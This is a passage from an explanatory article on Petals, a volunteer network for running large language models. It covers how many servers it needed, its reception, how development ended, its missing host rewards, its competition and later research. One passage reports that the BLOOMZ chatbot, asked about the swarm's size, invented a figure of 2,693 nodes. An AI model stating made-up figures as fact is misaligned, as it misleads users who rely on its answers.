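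Llama 3.1 405B needed the most servers, even at 4-bit precision. BLOOM came second, mainly because it ran at 8-bit precision. At 4 bits, it would have needed 11 servers, one fewer than Falcon 180B.

The move from BLOOM to Llama 2 cut the minimum number of servers from 22 to five, and a volunteer with a 24 GB card could hold more than half of Llama 2. With the same number of GPUs, the swarm could keep several copies online and survive the loss of a few hosts. Shorter chains of servers also help explain why Llama 2 was so much faster than BLOOM. The move to Llama 3.1 405B reversed these gains because each copy needed more servers again.

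Servers also need memory for temporary data, which widens the gap. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 blocks of about 1.6 GB each at 4 bits. If temporary data takes up 2–3 GB of an 8 GB card, as Petals estimated for BLOOM, three blocks fit and one copy of the model needs 42 servers. Llama 2 70B has 80 blocks of about 0.44 GB each, so eleven fit on the same card and eight servers are enough.

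## Volunteer numbers, reception and the end of development

No reliable, dated count of the public swarm's servers or volunteers appears to exist. The health monitor listed the servers online at a given moment, but the developers do not seem to have published totals from it. In December 2022, the month the swarm launched, Borzunov would not tell TechCrunch how large it was, saying only that "multiple" users with "GPUs of different capacity" had joined (*Petals is creating a free, distributed network for running text-generating AI*).

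In a conversation published in Hackaday's *BitTorrent for Language Models* (2023), the chatbot gave a figure of 2,693 nodes. It was running BLOOMZ, which received the text of the conversation but no data from the health monitor, so it could only make up a plausible number.

Petals' undated example of the monitor shows eight servers hosting a total of 119 BLOOM blocks. Two servers held 25 blocks each, three held 15 and three held eight. The two largest held 42% of the blocks, and each needed a data-centre card or several gaming cards, because 25 blocks take up about 63 GB at 8 bits. If the example is typical, the swarm depended heavily on a few well-equipped hosts.

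A complete model online proves that the swarm had enough memory, but it is weak evidence of how many people supplied it. When Willison used BLOOM on 2 January 2023, nine volunteers with 24 GB gaming cards could have been hosting it, or one lab with three 80 GB cards. By July 2023, the swarm needed less memory, because the weights of the three Llama models it then hosted came to about 103 GB at 4 bits, which would fit on two 80 GB cards.

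### First trials and reactions

Most early testers found that Petals worked but was slow. TechCrunch reporter Kyle Wiggers waited a couple of seconds for BLOOM to translate "cat" into Spanish and well over 20 seconds for more complex requests. An explanation of the meaning of life, about 75 words long, took nearly three minutes. That length is roughly 100 tokens, so BLOOM needed nearly two seconds per token, consistent with the developers' figure of one to two seconds. Wiggers called Petals noticeably slower than ChatGPT but pointed out that it was free.

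Willison was more enthusiastic and called Petals "a fascinating attempt" to deal with models far too big for a home computer. In March 2023 Hackaday found the chatbot "a little jerky", with noticeable pauses between words. When Hackaday's writer asked for a program to make a light blink, BLOOMZ replied that it could not write one. A faster network would not have fixed this weakness in the model. The writer still recommended Petals to people who wanted to experiment with BLOOM without a server farm.

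More servers let a swarm handle more people and give each client faster chains to choose from, but they do not remove the network delays within a chain. Techzine, a technology news site, was therefore too optimistic when it wrote that the model would run "at lightning speed" with enough contributors.

Privacy was the other common complaint, and the developers agreed with it. TechCrunch also noted that users could take up volunteers' GPUs with hate speech or very demanding apps. Colin Raffel of Hugging Face accepted that Petals would "face some issues" at first, but thought making large models easier to run was worth it.

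Some praise was about who would control AI. *Petals: LLMs of the people, by the people, for the people!*, a blog post from May 2023, discussed a leaked Google document on the threat from open models. The blogger was surprised that the document left out Petals, which could bring the fine-tuning of very large models to far more people. The post also noted that Petals relied on its volunteers' goodwill.

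In December 2023, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 354* that most AI policy assumes developers train models on supercomputers and then serve them from large clusters of closely connected machines (Clark, 2023). He argued that Petals cast doubt on the second assumption, because scattered computers on ordinary connections could serve models. They could also fine-tune them, which would make it harder to control how people adapt models.

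Clark's main evidence was the benchmark in which 14 servers ran BLOOM at a usable speed. This makes his scenario technically possible, but a public network outside central control would also need strangers to keep lending their GPUs for years, and the benchmark did not show that they would.

For researchers, access to a model's internals could matter more than speed. *Attributing Distributed LLMs with Petals* is a tutorial for Inseq, a Python library that estimates how much each part of a prompt influenced the output. Inseq can do this using gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. Calculating them requires working backwards through every block of the model, which Petals could do across volunteers' machines for models as large as LLaMA-65B and BLOOM.

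In a forum discussion in July 2023, one user reported an interesting session with the chatbot that ended when it hit a limit on requests. Another thought the idea would work only if it attracted an active community. In 2024, a commenter complained that Petals could not keep up with new models and that nobody wanted to split up a model that was a generation or two old. This was partly true, since the latest release dated from September 2023 and did not support Mixtral. The same person also complained about a shortage of hosts on AI Horde, a separate volunteer network.

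### The last changes to the code

RepositoryStats' *bigscience-workshop / petals* lists 11 releases, the last of which was version 2.2.0 on 6 September 2023. The chatbot's code last changed on 22 April 2024, and the main code on 7 September 2024, a year after that release.

In the year to late October 2026, Ecosyste.ms counted two new issues (bug reports or questions) and two proposed code changes, neither of which the developers had accepted. The Petals package had 292 downloads in the latest month, but that figure is a poor guide to the number of users. Automated systems also download packages, and the package index does not count anyone who followed the README's commands, which install Petals from GitHub.

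The project's stars on GitHub, which people use to bookmark code or show approval, rose from 9,386 on 30 January 2025 to 10,662 in October 2026, although the code did not change in that time. People evidently kept discovering Petals and liking the idea, but a star does not mean that someone ran the software, let alone hosted a block.

It is unclear whether the public swarm, monitor and chatbot still worked in late 2026. The most recent hint is in *An Explorative Study on Distributed Computing Techniques in Training and Inference*, where Hakim and Hasan (2025) wrote that they could connect to Petals as a server. They did not say when they had tried this or whether the swarm had a complete model online.

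### Who kept the project going

The developers do not appear to have announced an end to Petals or explained why they stopped. The project depended on very few people, which was a clear weakness. Ecosyste.ms counted 513 changes to the main code. Borzunov made 243 of them and a developer with the username justheuristic made 184, together 83% of the total. Borzunov also wrote nearly all of the chatbot's code.

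This concentration is documented, and it meant that the project could stall if two people turned to other work. Their reasons for doing so are not documented, but a new job was not necessarily the reason for everyone. Chumachenko was at Yandex when the first Petals paper came out, and Borzunov and colleagues listed him at another company, Neiro.ai, in December 2023. He still added Mixtral the following spring.

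### Bloom points and the lack of rewards

Volunteers had little to gain from hosting. In an early version of the README, BigScience gave two reasons to do it. Hosts who also used the model got faster replies, and some people might want to "give back", as BitTorrent users do when they share files they have already downloaded.

The comparison with BitTorrent has a weakness, because using Petals doesn't give people anything to share. Someone who downloads a file through BitTorrent ends up with the pieces that other people need, so sharing them takes no extra effort. A Petals client leaves the blocks on the servers, however long the conversation lasts.

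The developers knew that this might not attract enough hosts, so they planned "bloom points", which hosts would be able to spend on faster service, stronger security guarantees or perhaps other rewards. In their December 2023 paper, Borzunov and colleagues suggested that a few computers run by the project could regularly contact all the servers and give points to their owners.

Rewards would also have given servers a reason to cheat, because a server could collect points by sending back made-up numbers, which takes almost no computing. The visiting computers would have had to also act as the validators that the same paper proposed for catching wrong results. This made the scheme much harder to build than one that simply counted hosting time.

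There is no sign that bloom points ever launched. In December 2023, Borzunov and colleagues still described rewards only as something the project could introduce. The only reward hosts received was the option to show a name or link on the monitor.

The system worked fairly well when its users were also hosts. In a test with ten servers on a fast network, a single client generated 1.65 tokens of BLOOM text per second. When ten clients ran at once, one for each server, each generated 1.17 tokens per second, a drop of 29%. The danger was that large numbers of people would use the system without hosting, which the chatbot made very easy.

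Borzunov and colleagues wrote that the system "may experience an imbalance" of this kind, but they gave no figures showing that one had occurred. There is therefore good evidence that rewards were missing and that the developers saw this as a risk, but no direct evidence that a shortage of hosts ended the project. Points might not have solved such a shortage either. AI Horde gives its hosts "kudos", which move the hosts' own requests up the queue, yet the forum commenter in 2024 described that network as having very few hosts for its users.

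### Hosted APIs and models that fit at home

Petals also had growing competition. In 2022 Borzunov and colleagues had objected that hosted APIs gave researchers limited access and were too expensive for some projects. A company that offered the same open model cheaply would weaken the objection about price but not the one about access.

By August 2025, several companies were serving the same open models, and Willison had written an article about how their results differed. Hosted services remain a common way to use open models in 2026. Companies such as Fireworks, Together and DeepInfra run the models on their own machines and charge for use. Somebody building an app has an obvious reason to prefer such a service to volunteers, who can leave at any time. A researcher who wants to calculate gradients or insert extra layers has less reason to switch.

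People could also run more capable models at home, partly because of the same compression that had made Petals faster. At 4 bits, the weights of Llama 2 70B take up 35 GB, so they fit across two 24 GB gaming cards in one computer. Those of Mixtral 8x7B take up 23.5 GB, which is slightly too much for one such card once working memory is included. Someone with two such cards could run either model without a swarm and without showing their prompts to strangers.

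In August 2026, the developers of SwarmLLM, a newer volunteer network, ran a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on a gaming laptop with 8 GB of GPU memory. It generated 29.9 tokens a second, about five times the best speed that Petals advertised for Llama 2 70B. A model that small can't replace a very large one on difficult tasks, but people who only wanted a quick chat had little reason to wait while a chain of servers processed their request.

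The commenter who found Petals' models outdated also suggested that its developers give it up and contribute to llama.cpp or ExLlama, two programs for running compressed models on one's own computer. This shows that at least one potential user preferred local models. The only other evidence that either kind of competition drew people away from Petals is that both became stronger as it slowed down. There are no figures for how many users or hosts left for either.

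### Later work on volunteer inference

Researchers continued to build on Petals after its developers had stopped. In October 2025, Hakim and Hasan proposed a new way for a client to choose its chain of servers. Petals had one mode for short delays and another for high throughput, and they added a third intended to balance the two.

The method uses a genetic algorithm that starts with 100 candidate chains, each stored as a grid showing which server handles which block. It repeatedly combines pairs of candidates, makes random changes and keeps the better results. The user can then choose from a set of chains in which none is better than another on both delay and throughput.

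Hakim and Hasan never measured whether this made Petals faster. They wrote that Petals did not let them run a client in the public swarm and that they lacked the resources for a private swarm. They were mistaken about the client, since running one was the normal way to use Petals from Python. The client also selects the servers, so they could probably have tested their idea on the public swarm if it had a complete model online.

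Another problem is that the method tries to maximize the sum of the servers' throughputs, even though a higher sum can mean that each token takes longer. For example, two servers might each hold half of a model. If one processes 100 tokens a second and the other processes only one, the sum is 101, but a token takes 1/100 + 1/1 = 1.01 seconds to get through both. If each server processes 50 tokens a second, the sum is 100, but a token takes only 0.04 seconds.

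Sun and colleagues tested their changes and measured large gains over Petals' own rules. Their method first sets how many requests the swarm should be able to handle at once and places the blocks accordingly. It then sends each incoming request through the chain of servers with the lowest expected time, including any wait for a server to have enough free memory. Planning for more simultaneous requests shortens the waits but makes each token take longer, because servers that set aside more memory for attention caches can hold fewer blocks.

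They also built a simulator that needs no GPUs to predict a swarm's speed, which could help other researchers who cannot afford a private swarm. In their December 2025 paper, they still called Petals "the leading system" for running language models on computers in different places. Most newer systems that split a model across machines are for data centres, where the connections are much faster.

SwarmLLM is one attempt to build a public volunteer network again. It was still in alpha testing in September 2026, and its developers were updating it regularly. It splits models between computers the same way as Petals, and new members join the public swarm automatically, without changing their router's settings.

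SwarmLLM also has an optional defence against the privacy problem that Petals left unsolved. The user's own computer runs the first and last parts of the model, and other people's computers run only the middle. Those computers receive vectors that have already been through several layers, so they cannot recover the prompt by looking the vectors up in the public embedding table. This adds about one round trip per token.

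The project advertises models with 70 billion parameters or more, but its example of a model split across two continents has only 14 billion and ran on three machines. At 4 bits each, the model's weights would take up about 7 GB, so a single gaming card with 12 GB of memory could normally run it.

Newer uses of language models also need more memory on volunteers' computers. OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that can run on SwarmLLM, sends about 14,600 tokens of instructions before its user types anything, more than the 8,192 tokens that the Petals chatbot allowed for a whole conversation with Llama 2. Even with a 3-billion-parameter model, the attention cache for a prompt of that length takes about 5 GB.

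SwarmLLM has not settled how to reward volunteers either. It records credits, but they are dormant and do not affect anyone's service. Users who prefer not to rely on volunteers can add an account with any of 12 commercial providers and send their requests there from the same program.
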